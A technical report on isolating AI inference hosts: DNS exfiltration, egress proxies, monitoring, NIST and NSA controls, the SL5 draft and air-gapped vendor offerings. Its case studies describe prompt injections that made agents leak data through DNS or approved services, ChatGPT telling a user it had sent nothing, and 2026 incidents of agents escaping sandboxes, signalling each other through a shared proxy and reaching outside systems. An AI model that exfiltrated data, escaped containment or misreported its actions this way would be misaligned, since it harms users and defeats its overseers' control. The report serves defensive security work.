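A machine can leak data through name lookups even if it cannot open outside connections. Suppose an attacker owns attacker.example and malicious code on the machine looks up "password123.attacker.example". An ordinary internal name server has no record of the name, so it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's name server. The attacker can then read the password from the query, even if no reply comes back.

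A firewall that blocks web traffic does not prevent this if the machine can still use a resolver, a server that looks up names for it. The routing rules in *Locked-down defences* protect the local network but leave resolvers reachable, so this channel stays open.

Machines behind an egress proxy rarely need to look up outside names, because the proxy does it for them. The internal resolver can therefore answer from a fixed list of internal names and reply that any other name does not exist, without forwarding the query. If a program has to look up an outside name itself, the operator can add that exact name to the list. The firewall should also block lookups sent to any other resolver. Encrypted lookups sent over HTTPS have to pass through the proxy, which refuses them unless the outside resolver is on its allowlist.

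The proxy has to check each hostname against the allowlist before looking it up in DNS. Otherwise, a refused request would already have sent the name to the attacker's server. Claude Code's proxy checks the name first. Wildcard entries weaken this protection because a rule that allows every name ending in "example.com" lets a machine send arbitrary text, as part of a hostname, to whoever runs that domain's name servers.

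NIST classes name lookups as control traffic, which helps the network operate, and tells organisations to prevent unauthorised exchanges of this traffic with outside networks. Refused lookups are also worth logging, because a burst of long, random-looking names may be an attempt to send data out.

### Monitoring permitted traffic

An inference cluster is easier to monitor than an office network because its machines contact the same few destinations every day. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) recommends mapping the routes data takes, which makes unusual traffic easier to identify. The connection table for the two-node cluster is a small map of this kind.

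Refused connections make the most useful alerts. A correctly configured server should not need to contact an unlisted destination, so a refusal points to a configuration error or an intruder. NSA's *Capability 5.1* gives the example of a network that automatically blocks a device from reaching resources outside its permitted scope and raises an alert.

To spot misuse of permitted destinations, the operator needs a baseline of the usual volume, direction and timing of traffic between each machine and each destination. NIST suggests looking for departures from the expected volume and type of traffic. It also recommends watching for beaconing, the regular short connections that malicious software makes to its controller. Direction can reveal a leak that total volume would hide. The staging machine receives many gigabytes from Hugging Face but sends very little, so an upload of 50 megabytes should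 trigger an alert.

An attacker can stay below an alert's threshold. If the log collector normally sends 200 megabytes a day and the alert triggers at 300, the attacker could add nearly 100 megabytes a day unnoticed, enough for about 33,000 pages of plain text. A bandwidth cap of 300 megabytes a day would block any traffic beyond that, but it would not stop this leak either.

After a leak, a hostname-level log shows which machine sent data, to which hostname, when, and how much. If the log records 40 kilobytes sent to GitHub, an investigator can tell that the connection carried too little to contain stolen model weights. But 40 kilobytes could hold 13 pages of a patient's file or hundreds of access keys, and the log does not show which GitHub account received the data. A decrypting proxy can also record the full URL and a fingerprint of the credential, which may identify the account.

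When injected instructions lead a model to send data through an approved service, even a detailed log shows only a successful, authorised request, according to Anthropic. The company therefore favours inspecting what tools return before the model reads it, and says a small, fast model can do this.

Keeping the full content of every request would help an investigator, but would create another store of confidential data to protect. The NSA lists recording raw network traffic among its monitoring options, but this adds little for HTTPS unless the proxy decrypts the traffic.

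The proxy's logs should go to a separate machine, so that someone who breaks into the proxy cannot erase them. These logs are especially useful when isolation hides the host from other security tools. When corporate security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the barrier containing Claude also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. Confidential computing can similarly limit what security tools can monitor on an inference host.

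### What NIST and the NSA recommend

The main NIST control for this design is SC-7, boundary protection. It requires organisations to monitor traffic at a system's edge and at key points inside it, and to connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces, such as firewalls and proxies. The current wording is in *System and Communications Protection*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

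Among the numbered additions to SC-7, SC-7(5) requires default deny, SC-7(8) requires selected traffic to pass through authenticated proxies, and SC-7(10) requires measures against exfiltration, including regular tests. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. NIST Mapper's *SC-7* lists default deny and authenticated proxies in the moderate and high baselines, but it doesn't list SC-7(10) in any baseline. An operator can therefore meet even the high baseline without testing whether data can get out. SC-7(8) does not specify how finely the proxy must filter, so a proxy that checks only hostnames could satisfy it.

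The connection tests on the two-node cluster already cover direct routes out, but exfiltration tests are still worth adding. The tester could try to send a harmless file through a name lookup, through an upload to a different account at a permitted site, and through a request to an allowed name that leads to an internal address. Each attempt should fail and trigger an alert.

The NSA's advice follows the principle of zero trust, which assumes that attackers may already be inside the network. The agency criticises organisations for investing mainly in defences at the network's edge. It cites a 2013 breach in which criminals used a heating contractor's login to enter a US retailer's network, reach the payment systems and steal details of about 40 million cards.

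An egress proxy alone would leave a similar gap, because it does not stop a compromised GPU host from attacking the log collector over the internal network. The NSA recommends dividing networks into small segments and controlling the traffic in and out of each one. It also recommends software-defined networking, in which a central controller sets the rules for many devices, but warns that the controller can become a priority target. An egress proxy can become one too, since anyone who can edit its allowlist can open a route out. The proxy's management interface belongs on the same restricted network as the servers' management controllers.

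## How data has escaped through restricted egress

The best-documented leaks through restricted egress come from tool sandboxes, not GPU inference hosts. A sandbox runs code that a model has written, so an attacker who can influence the model may already have a program running inside. On a GPU host, the attacker would first have to break into the serving software. In both places, the hostile program then has to get data past the network rules.

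Security researchers found most of these weaknesses and demonstrated them with sample data. The cases therefore show which defences failed, but not how much data criminals have taken this way.

### Name lookup left open

ChatGPT can write and run Python code to analyse files that users upload. OpenAI designed the container that runs this code to have no direct internet access. Users can also choose GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that other people have built. Some GPTs send data to outside services, but ChatGPT shows the user the destination and asks for approval before sending anything.

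Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a ChatGPT container that blocked ordinary internet connections but could still look up domain names, so a program inside could leak data in its queries. The replies could carry instructions back, which gave the researchers remote control of the container. The results of their commands went straight to their server, bypassing the checks on ChatGPT's answers.

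After a single malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a website offering productivity tips, ChatGPT could leak a summary of every new message. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, and Check Point Research demonstrated this with one that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The user saw no request for approval, because the model treated the container as unable to send data out. When the user asked, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the file anywhere. A limit on traffic volume would not stop such a leak, because a name and a diagnosis take up only a few dozen bytes.

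OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and the researchers published their account on 30 March.

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for customers' AI agents in small virtual machines, had the same weakness. AWS advertised its Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in this mode could look up any public domain name. The researchers hid instructions in a spreadsheet file. An agent that read the file could then generate code that carried out those instructions, which let the researchers control the virtual machine through name lookups.

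They used that control to copy sample customer records and access keys from the account's cloud storage. How much a real attacker could have taken depended on the interpreter's permissions, which were often broad. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the account and every password in its secrets manager.

AWS took seven and a half months to close the channel. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November because of unspecified "other factors". In December, it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS explained that Sandbox mode lets code access S3, Amazon's storage service, and that S3 operations need name lookup. BeyondTrust disclosed the channel publicly on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked it on 15 April.

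AWS's explanation justifies letting the sandbox look up S3's names, but not other names. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same weakness to AWS in November 2025 and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers had noticed that the sandbox held an address for uploading logs to S3, so it had to be able to look up at least that name. They then tried google.com, and that lookup also succeeded.

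They also found that AgentCore's metadata service provided credentials without requiring a session token. This matters most for AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's main program, because an attacker who could trick that program into fetching an address of their choice might obtain its credentials. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents have required the token. Unit 42 adds that customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful permissions because they trusted the promise of isolation. They might have given the interpreters less access if they had known the isolation was partial.

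Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the service again on 26 April 2026. In Sandbox mode, domain names outside AWS no longer resolved, but AWS names did. Of the tested services, only S3 accepted connections. S3 access had therefore never required the sandbox to resolve names outside AWS.

Gebala then ran the test in VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's private network. This network had no route to the internet, yet google.com still resolved, because AWS's standard resolver forwards queries to outside name servers. Gebala did not set up a server to receive data, but the DNS path that the earlier researchers had used was open. A DNS firewall that permitted only AWS names closed it.

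Without DNS filtering, moving from Sandbox mode to VPC mode would have left the channel open. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes one specialist who urged customers in March to move critical work to VPC mode immediately. AWS later stopped this leak with a stricter perimeter rule, which is evidence against another expert's claim to the magazine that the case proved perimeter controls inadequate for AI agents that run code.

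Name lookup is a slow way to move data. BeyondTrust's demonstration fitted at most 60 characters of output into each lookup. At that rate, a page of text takes about 50 lookups, and an access key may fit in one. The 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than 13 billion lookups.

### Errors in the filter

Anthropic publishes the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as an open-source package called Sandbox Runtime. According to GitLab's advisory, a fault in the package let sandboxed code reach the network when the allowlist was empty. Anthropic fixed the fault in late 2025.

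The fault left the filter off for the most cautious users, who had allowed no connections. They could easily have missed it, because they would have discovered it only by trying to reach a forbidden site, and users who need no connections have no reason to try.

A filter that checks a command's wording can also miss what the command does. Snowflake, a data-storage company, let its Cortex agent run certain commands without human approval because they normally just display a file. Willison (2026) described an attack in which instructions hidden in a code repository led the agent to use one of these commands to download and run malware. Snowflake has since fixed the vulnerability. Willison distrusts any filter based on wording. He prefers to assume that an agent's commands can do anything the surrounding system permits, and to set the limits in that system.

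The flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation, is harder to fix. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported it on 13 October 2026, a day after the security startup AIR published the research. Customers can restrict a sandbox to approved destinations. AIR's researchers created a special certificate and sent it from the sandbox to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted a server the researchers controlled and passed data to it.

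The sandbox itself connected only to the approved server, so the traffic looked normal to the filter. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to develop a patch and did not yet know how it would do so. AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw, but could not rule it out.

An operator that runs the approved server itself can defend it without relying on Vercel, by denying the server's outbound traffic by default so that checking a certificate cannot make it connect to an unapproved machine. The operator cannot do this for a public service on its allowlist.

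### Permitted destinations as drop boxes

Data leaked from Claude Cowork through a connection that its network filter was meant to allow. The attacker placed a file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account in the folder that the user had shared with Claude. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork cannot work without access to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly".

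Security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described the same way to get data out of Claude's chat service in October 2025, some months before Anthropic released Cowork.

Anthropic's fix is a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Without this block, an attacker might have used those servers to send data to other addresses, much as AIR used the approved server in the Vercel case.

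CoSAI, a coalition of companies working on AI security, similarly distinguishes between reaching a service and being allowed to act there. In its example, the permissions of an agent at a gym specified which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action and resource.

The repaired Sandbox mode in AgentCore may still have a weakness of this kind. Code there can reach S3, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account and store data. Gebala suggests, without having tested it, that a hijacked agent could copy data into an attacker's bucket if its role had permission to write there. Gebala recommends narrowing the role, but the victim's permissions made no difference in the Cowork attack because the attacker supplied their own key. A rule that also checked each request's destination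 bucket would cover both cases.

Attackers can use permitted destinations to bring hostile code in as well as to send data out. In October 2026, Willison described an attack that the security company Parameter Labs had found on ChatGPT's web page. The page displays small interactive programs in a restricted frame, and a flaw in a component for typing mathematics let such a program insert content outside its frame. Browser rules limited scripts to those from a few approved sites, but one of these was YouTube, which had a function that could return a script of the attacker's choosing. This let an attacker create a shareable link that could expose the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and paid Parameter Labs $5,000.

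### What carries over to GPU hosts

None of these demonstrations involved model weights. A permitted storage service is a more serious risk for weights than name lookup, because it accepts large files by design. If a GPU host can write to a public storage service, an intruder may be able to upload the whole model to an address on the allowlist.

Several of the weaknesses could appear in an inference cluster in almost the same form:

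| Weakness in a sandbox | Where it could appear in a cluster | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open name lookup | A cloud provider's standard resolver | Look up an outside name from every host, which should fail |
| Filter off when the list is empty | Proxy rules for hosts that need no outside access | Try a forbidden connection while the list is empty |
| Approved server that contacts others | Log collector or internal registry | Apply default deny to that server too |
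| Shared service that accepts any account | Cloud storage or log analysis | Permit only the organisation's own account |
| Credentials from the metadata service | GPU servers rented from a cloud provider | Block access to the service, or require tokens and narrow the role |

Gebala's test in VPC mode is the most relevant, because many organisations run GPU hosts in private cloud networks. A compromised host on such a network could leak prompts and keys through the provider's DNS resolver even after the operator removes the internet gateway. Every web connection would fail, so the operator might wrongly conclude that the host is isolated.

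### Whether sandboxing is enough

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had reached the systems of outside organisations from test environments (Harvard, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). The disclosures started a dispute over whether any sandbox can hold a capable agent. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a failure of alignment, the effort to give models the aims their developers intend. Many security specialists blame the sandboxes.

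Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives reasons to doubt that isolation will be enough in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Green points out that OpenAI's environment restricted egress to an internal proxy for downloading software packages. The agents got through the proxy by exploiting previously unknown flaws. An allowlist cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the attack targets the machine that enforces the allowlist.

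Willison quotes a passage in which Green describes agents in separate sandboxes leaving instructions for one another in a shared package cache. Agents that read the instructions changed their behavior. Green argues that email, Slack messages and shared documents could play the same role for personal assistants. One message could hijack an assistant, which would then pass it on to others, the way a worm copies itself from machine to machine. This could happen even if every sandbox worked correctly, because the assistants need these channels to do their jobs.

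Green cites OpenAI research showing that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, but says nobody has yet seen one spread outside a laboratory. He also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI had closed a similar opening in ChatGPT seven months earlier.

Virtual machines have also failed to contain a model. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits on its test of GPT 5.6-Cyber. The tester had expected the model to escape, and reported that it did so often enough to remove all doubt. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that can be attacked, including the software that runs its display.

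The best reply to Green's post is an earlier piece, Alderson's *ai safety vs security*, which argues that the sandboxes failed because they were badly designed and that any competent reviewer would have rejected them. In a later batch of OpenAI incidents, the filter blocked POST requests but left other ways to send data out. The allowlist also admitted every name under Microsoft's cloud storage domain. The sandbox did not check that these names led to Microsoft's servers, and agents inside it could change which server a name led to. They could therefore use an approved name to reach any server. A proxy that looks up each name itself would have prevented this.

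Alderson also notes that on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff worked out that the agents were using the package proxy as a message board and a route to other machines, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face was breached about two weeks later. After its own incidents, Anthropic said it was setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, which suggests to Alderson that the clusters had not done so before.

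The Anthropic incidents support the same argument. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models therefore had no network barrier to defeat in those tests, although Harvard's article describes them as breaking through a sandbox.

Other specialists are harsher. Willison also quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have carried out the OpenAI escape with the right supporting software. In *'Really embarrassing': SA expert on OpenAI's agent escape*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that Dominic White of the security company Orange Cyberdefense blamed the escape on embarrassingly basic flaws. Before the incidents, Brooker (2026) had argued that an agent's tools need strict, predictable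 limits imposed from outside the agent.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much better OpenAI's sandboxes could have been. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, but Alderson notes that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. Green's own account partly supports the critics. He says an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. He also says that after the proxy crashed in July, the company rebuilt it without patching a flaw that had been public for weeks.

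Alderson's main proposal is to run tests of hacking ability only on clusters with no internet access. This would address Green's argument about unknown flaws in a proxy, since an agent that took over the proxy would still have no route to the internet. It would not address the worm argument, because an email assistant has to read messages from strangers and would be useless if cut off. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that the security industry is now looking beyond sandboxes for ways to control agents while keeping them useful.

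A GPU inference host is much easier to isolate than an email assistant because it doesn't need to read email, browse the web, or use a package cache that other machines write to. The internal registry still needs care because it resembles the proxy that OpenAI's agents broke through. It should give GPU hosts read-only access and serve only files that the staging machine has already imported. If the registry fetched missing files from the internet, a compromised host could send data out by hiding it in the names of the files it requested.

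## How an air-gapped inference site works

An air-gapped site has no egress proxy because it has no outside connection for a proxy to control. The GPU hosts can run much as they do in the two-node cluster, where every connection already stays inside the network. But the staging machine can't be connected to that network, and users can't connect from outside the site. Staff also need a procedure for every file that crosses the boundary.

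### Working inside the boundary

An analyst at an isolated government site works at a terminal in a guarded building and logs in through an identity server on the same network. The analyst's request then takes the same path as the bank employee's, entirely inside the boundary. The model cannot search the web, so it can use last week's news only if someone has imported that news.

The two-node cluster already has internal name, time and package services. At an isolated site, the time server has to follow a precise local clock or a satellite receiver, and the package registry must be well stocked, because nobody can download a missing item when something breaks. The registry in Google's air-gapped appliance includes container images, operating systems, firmware and virtual machine templates, according to the company's *Modify system artifacts*. Google also tells customers to download the manuals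 before they install its isolated systems.

Analysts also need email and shared documents to do much with the model's answers. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) describes a package that runs Microsoft's email, document and messaging servers on the customer's own hardware. The control plane, the software that creates and manages everything else, normally runs in Microsoft's cloud, but at a disconnected site it runs in a virtual machine on the premises.

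The boundary can enclose more than one building. Google's air-gapped system can spread work across several data centres, so that a failure at one does not stop the service. The links between the buildings are then part of the isolated network, and they need encryption and physical protection because an attacker could tap a cable without entering any of the buildings.

### Bringing a model in

Google publishes a complete import procedure for its air-gapped appliance in *Update and patch device*. An administrator downloads the update on a connected laptop, checks Google's digital signature, and copies the files to a USB drive. On a machine inside the boundary, the administrator checks the signature again and unpacks the files. A single command then loads them into the local registry and upgrades the clusters, services, operating systems, network switch and storage, finishing each step before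 starting the next.

A new model can follow the same route, although the weights need some checks of their own.

The administrator first confirms that the files are genuine. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and if it matches the publisher's value, the file has almost certainly not changed since the publisher calculated it. Google accepts SHA-256 and MD5 hashes for checking its software. SHA-256 is safer because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A digital signature also shows that the file came from someone who holds the publisher's signing key.

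The second signature check, inside the boundary, protects against tampering on the laptop or the USB drive. The isolated machine should already hold the publisher's public key, because if the key arrives on the same drive, an attacker who controls the laptop can replace the package, the signature and the key together.

A genuine file may still be dangerous, so the next step is to scan it. For isolated installations, Splunk suggests scanning container images for known vulnerabilities before saving them as archive files and carrying them across. For models, the administrator should refuse weight formats that can run code when loaded, and review any code that comes with the weights.

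The SL5 draft standard, a proposed set of rules for protecting the most valuable models, adds a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Everything from outside waits there until automated screening clears it. Files that fail go into quarantine, where people review all of them or a sample.

The screening also checks for material designed to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions in a document. The drafters concede that current detectors cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers, so they want organisations to record which detector version screened each item. Staff can then scan it again when detectors improve. An operator could apply the same rule to documents that analysts import for a model to read.

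Once the model is inside, the administrator can load it on a single test host with no access to real records. A useful test is to ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those from the same files on a connected machine. A large difference may point to a damaged file or a wrong setting. The comparison would not reveal a model trained to misbehave only when it reads a rare phrase, because both copies would behave normally during the test.

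If the tests go well, the administrator replaces the old model on one host at a time and keeps a copy of the old one in case the new one fails. Some operators automate this stage. Palantir's *Introduction* describes Apollo, the company's program for managing software upgrades across connected and air-gapped sites.

### Carrying files or using a data diode

For years, staff at the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) often moved software onto classified networks by burning CDs and carrying them across. Mohseni (2025) calls this "sneaker-net" in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so a model with 405 billion parameters would fill more than 1,100 of them.

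A portable drive can hold the whole model, but it can also carry data out if someone takes it back to the connected side, so a careful site keeps or destroys every drive that enters. Write-once discs reduce this risk for small files because nobody can add data to a disc after the burning software has closed it.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design that uses a single strand of optical fibre. The sending side has a light source and the receiving side has a sensor, so no signal can travel back, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends.

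OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* describes a setup in which software on the outer side collects a file and places it in a shared folder. The diode copies the file to a folder on the inner side, where a second copy of the software picks it up. The sender can't receive confirmation that the file arrived, because the diode carries data only inward.

Ordinary file-transfer programs depend on such confirmations, so a diode needs its own transfer software. The receiving side can detect missing or damaged data with a hash, but a person may then have to request the file again by telephone. At one gigabit per second, the 810 gigabytes of weights in the 405-billion-parameter model would take just under two hours to cross.

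A site with an inward diode is not air-gapped in the strict sense, because a network path exists in one direction. The diode also does not stop malicious files from entering, so the operator has to scan all incoming files as carefully as files on a USB drive.

US agencies and their suppliers increasingly automate these transfers. In 2025, DISA replaced its discs with a cross-domain system from AWS. According to ExecutiveGov's *DISA boosts DevSecOps support through software integration*, the AWS system connects systems at impact level 5, which hold sensitive unclassified data, to those at level 6, which hold classified data. Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025), a sales brochure, describes how Apollo similarly passes software to isolated networks through Everfox's cross-domain devices.

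Automating updates gets security fixes to isolated hosts sooner, but it would also quickly deliver a malicious update to many sites if the update passed the checks. Operators can limit the damage by sending each release to one test site first and requiring a person to approve the next stage.

### Sending a result out

Some of the model's output has to leave the site. For example, an analyst may need to send a two-page summary to colleagues on an unclassified network. She saves the summary as plain text and submits it for export. A second person, who did not write the summary, reads it and signs an approval.

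The file then goes to a cross-domain guard, which checks the approval, the file type and the size. The guard also searches the text for forbidden material, such as classification markings or patient numbers. If the file passes, the guard releases it through an outward one-way link and keeps a record. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* lists comparable controls for outward transfers, including rules on permitted content and a detailed audit trail.

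Plain text is easier to review than a word-processor file, which can contain comments, earlier drafts and hidden fields. A model can still conceal data in its choice of words, and neither a reviewer nor a keyword search is likely to detect it. The guard should therefore accept short, simple files and reject anything that the recipient does not need.

An inward diode and an outward diode together form a two-way path. An attacker who had planted a program inside could send it instructions through one and receive stolen data through the other. The site's security then depends on the guard's checks. A site that exports only a few pages a week could omit the outward diode and have staff carry out approved printouts instead.

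### The SL5 draft standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, a first draft from March 2026, applies these methods to the weights of the most advanced models. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says it aims to enable US AI companies to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so.

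The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom chips, so that companies have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The measures supplement NIST's catalogue of controls, and the complete standard will build on US government rules for classified cloud systems. A company could follow every measure in the draft and still lack much of what SL5 would require.

The network design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network, but it can span several sites joined by encrypted links. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that contain the protected models and the systems that need direct access to their weights. Training and inference both take place in these enclaves.

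Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network can send requests to a model in an enclave and receive its answers. A hardware limit on outbound data keeps the model's weights from leaving the enclave over this connection. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media under guard.

Strictly speaking, the air gap surrounds the SL5 network as a whole. The drafters also call the enclaves air-gapped, but an enclave that answers requests has a network path to the rest of the SL5 network.

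**Code.** Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and staff may not write and run programs there interactively. The rest of the SL5 network is more permissive because its users need to experiment. In automated AI research, a primary use of the design, a protected model writes code for experiments. That code runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges, so an error or a hostile instruction in it does not give it direct access to the weights.

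The rule extends to the GPUs and other AI chips in the enclaves, which have to reject unsigned firmware and unsigned calculation routines. They also have to prevent the computer that controls them from accessing protected data in their memory. The drafters worry that an attacker could combine several harmless routines into one that leaks data, so they suggest firmware could allow routines to run only in an approved order. Chipmakers have to design such features into the hardware, so AI companies need to ask for them years before delivery.

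**Links between sites.** Traffic between two sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the other. Any link that carries enclave traffic out of a protected area must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even though the traffic is already encrypted.

**Rooms.** Every system with network access to protected information has to be in a "red zone", a room or building that follows US intelligence standards:

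- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier without windows, except where safety codes require them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and filters on the power supply prevent an attacker from learning about the computers' activity from their electricity use.
- All equipment uses cables, and staff remove or disable wireless parts. Cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden.
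- Entrances have two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside.
- At least two authorised people have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding, which reduces signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. This layer is required partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary a computer's emissions to send a message.

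The design suits a laboratory's internal research much better than a public service. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible components, so customers on the internet could not send requests to a model inside it. A company that sold access to the same model online would need another design for the hosts that serve customers. The draft does not settle how to protect the copies of the model on those hosts, a problem that RAND left to further research.

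### Questions the draft leaves open

The drafters do not know whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, or whether checks on the order of calculations will work for ordinary training and inference. They also have not decided whether an enclave needs only its own rack or a separate room or building, which would greatly affect the cost of adapting an existing data centre.

Training is also difficult because AI companies may want to spread one training run across several sites, which would have to exchange large amounts of data about the weights. The ban on direct links between enclaves and the limit on outbound data would make this exchange slow or impossible. The drafters list this problem as a key open question.

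Self-certification may be the draft's most serious weakness. A company's own security officer can certify that its rooms meet the intelligence standards, whereas a government agency normally accredits rooms that hold classified intelligence. The drafters ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A company under pressure to open a data centre would have a reason to overlook a defect, so an outside inspection seems worth the delay.

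Other questions depend on government help or local law. Private companies cannot ordinarily buy the strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies for government users, and the proposal does not settle whether the best commercial ones are enough. It also leaves open how to vet staff who are not US citizens and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the proposed monitoring.

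### Government and commercial deployments

Several companies sell AI systems for isolated networks. These systems differ in who owns the building and how much of the isolation the customer has to provide.

Palantir and NVIDIA announced a joint offering on 29 June 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron*. It runs Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, for US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that customers can use their own hardware, train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The retrained weights need protection because they contain knowledge of an agency's operations.

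NVIDIA defines an air-gapped environment as completely isolated from unsecured networks. This definition allows connections to other secure networks. In a 2024 brochure, Palantir reported that Apollo was managing software on SIPR and JWICS, which carry US secret and top secret information. A customer could therefore install an air-gapped system on a single isolated cluster or on a classified network that reaches many buildings.

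The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud comes as racks of equipment for the customer's building. It needs no connection to Google or the internet, and Google describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google made its Gemini models generally available on this version in August 2025.

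A separate version, called connected, keeps a link to Google's cloud. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes running Gemini in confidential virtual machines on the customer's premises, so that prompts stay on the local network. The protected memory can also hide Gemini's unpublished weights from the customer's administrators. This version suits an organisation that wants to keep its records in the building but does not need an air gap.

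Azure Local, which runs Microsoft cloud services on customers' own hardware, normally has to connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). A version for permanently disconnected sites became available in February 2026. Microsoft offers large AI models on this version only to customers it considers qualified.

Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* explains that customers need Microsoft's approval for disconnected operation and download the installation files through the ordinary Azure website. In the first release, the Kubernetes service failed completely at fully air-gapped sites, according to a Computer Weekly critique that cites Microsoft's own list of known problems. Many AI serving systems run on Kubernetes, so a buyer should test the current release with every external cable unplugged.

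AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs separate data centres for classified work, so customers do not have to build their own. AWS describes its Top Secret-East region, which opened in 2014, as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Customers there can use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). AWS has since added Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 in a region for secret information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

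Data enters AWS's classified regions through a controlled service called AWS Diode, according to the company's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). This kind of air gap disconnects the network from the internet, but many government customers share that network, so they still need access controls to keep their records separate.

AWS GovCloud is not air-gapped, though it is easy to confuse with these regions. It serves government agencies and regulated industries, and has offered Claude Fable 5.1 since September 2026. AWS (2026) calls it a "physically and logically isolated boundary". GovCloud may use separate buildings and machines, but AWS publishes instructions for transferring data between it and the commercial regions over the network.

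| Deployment | Who provides the site | Type of separation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret regions | AWS | Physically separate from the internet, with controlled transfers |
| Google, air-gapped version | Customer | Physically separate |
| Microsoft, disconnected version | Customer | Physically separate if the customer removes every outside link |
| Palantir and NVIDIA | Customer | Depends on the agency's network |
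| AWS GovCloud | AWS | Separate infrastructure, but only logically isolated from outside networks |
| Google, connected version | Customer | Logically isolated |

These classifications rest largely on the vendors' descriptions. A customer with equipment on its own premises can trace the cables and test for outside connections. Customers of an AWS region cannot inspect the whole data centre, so they have to rely on government accreditation.

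## What can still cross an air gap

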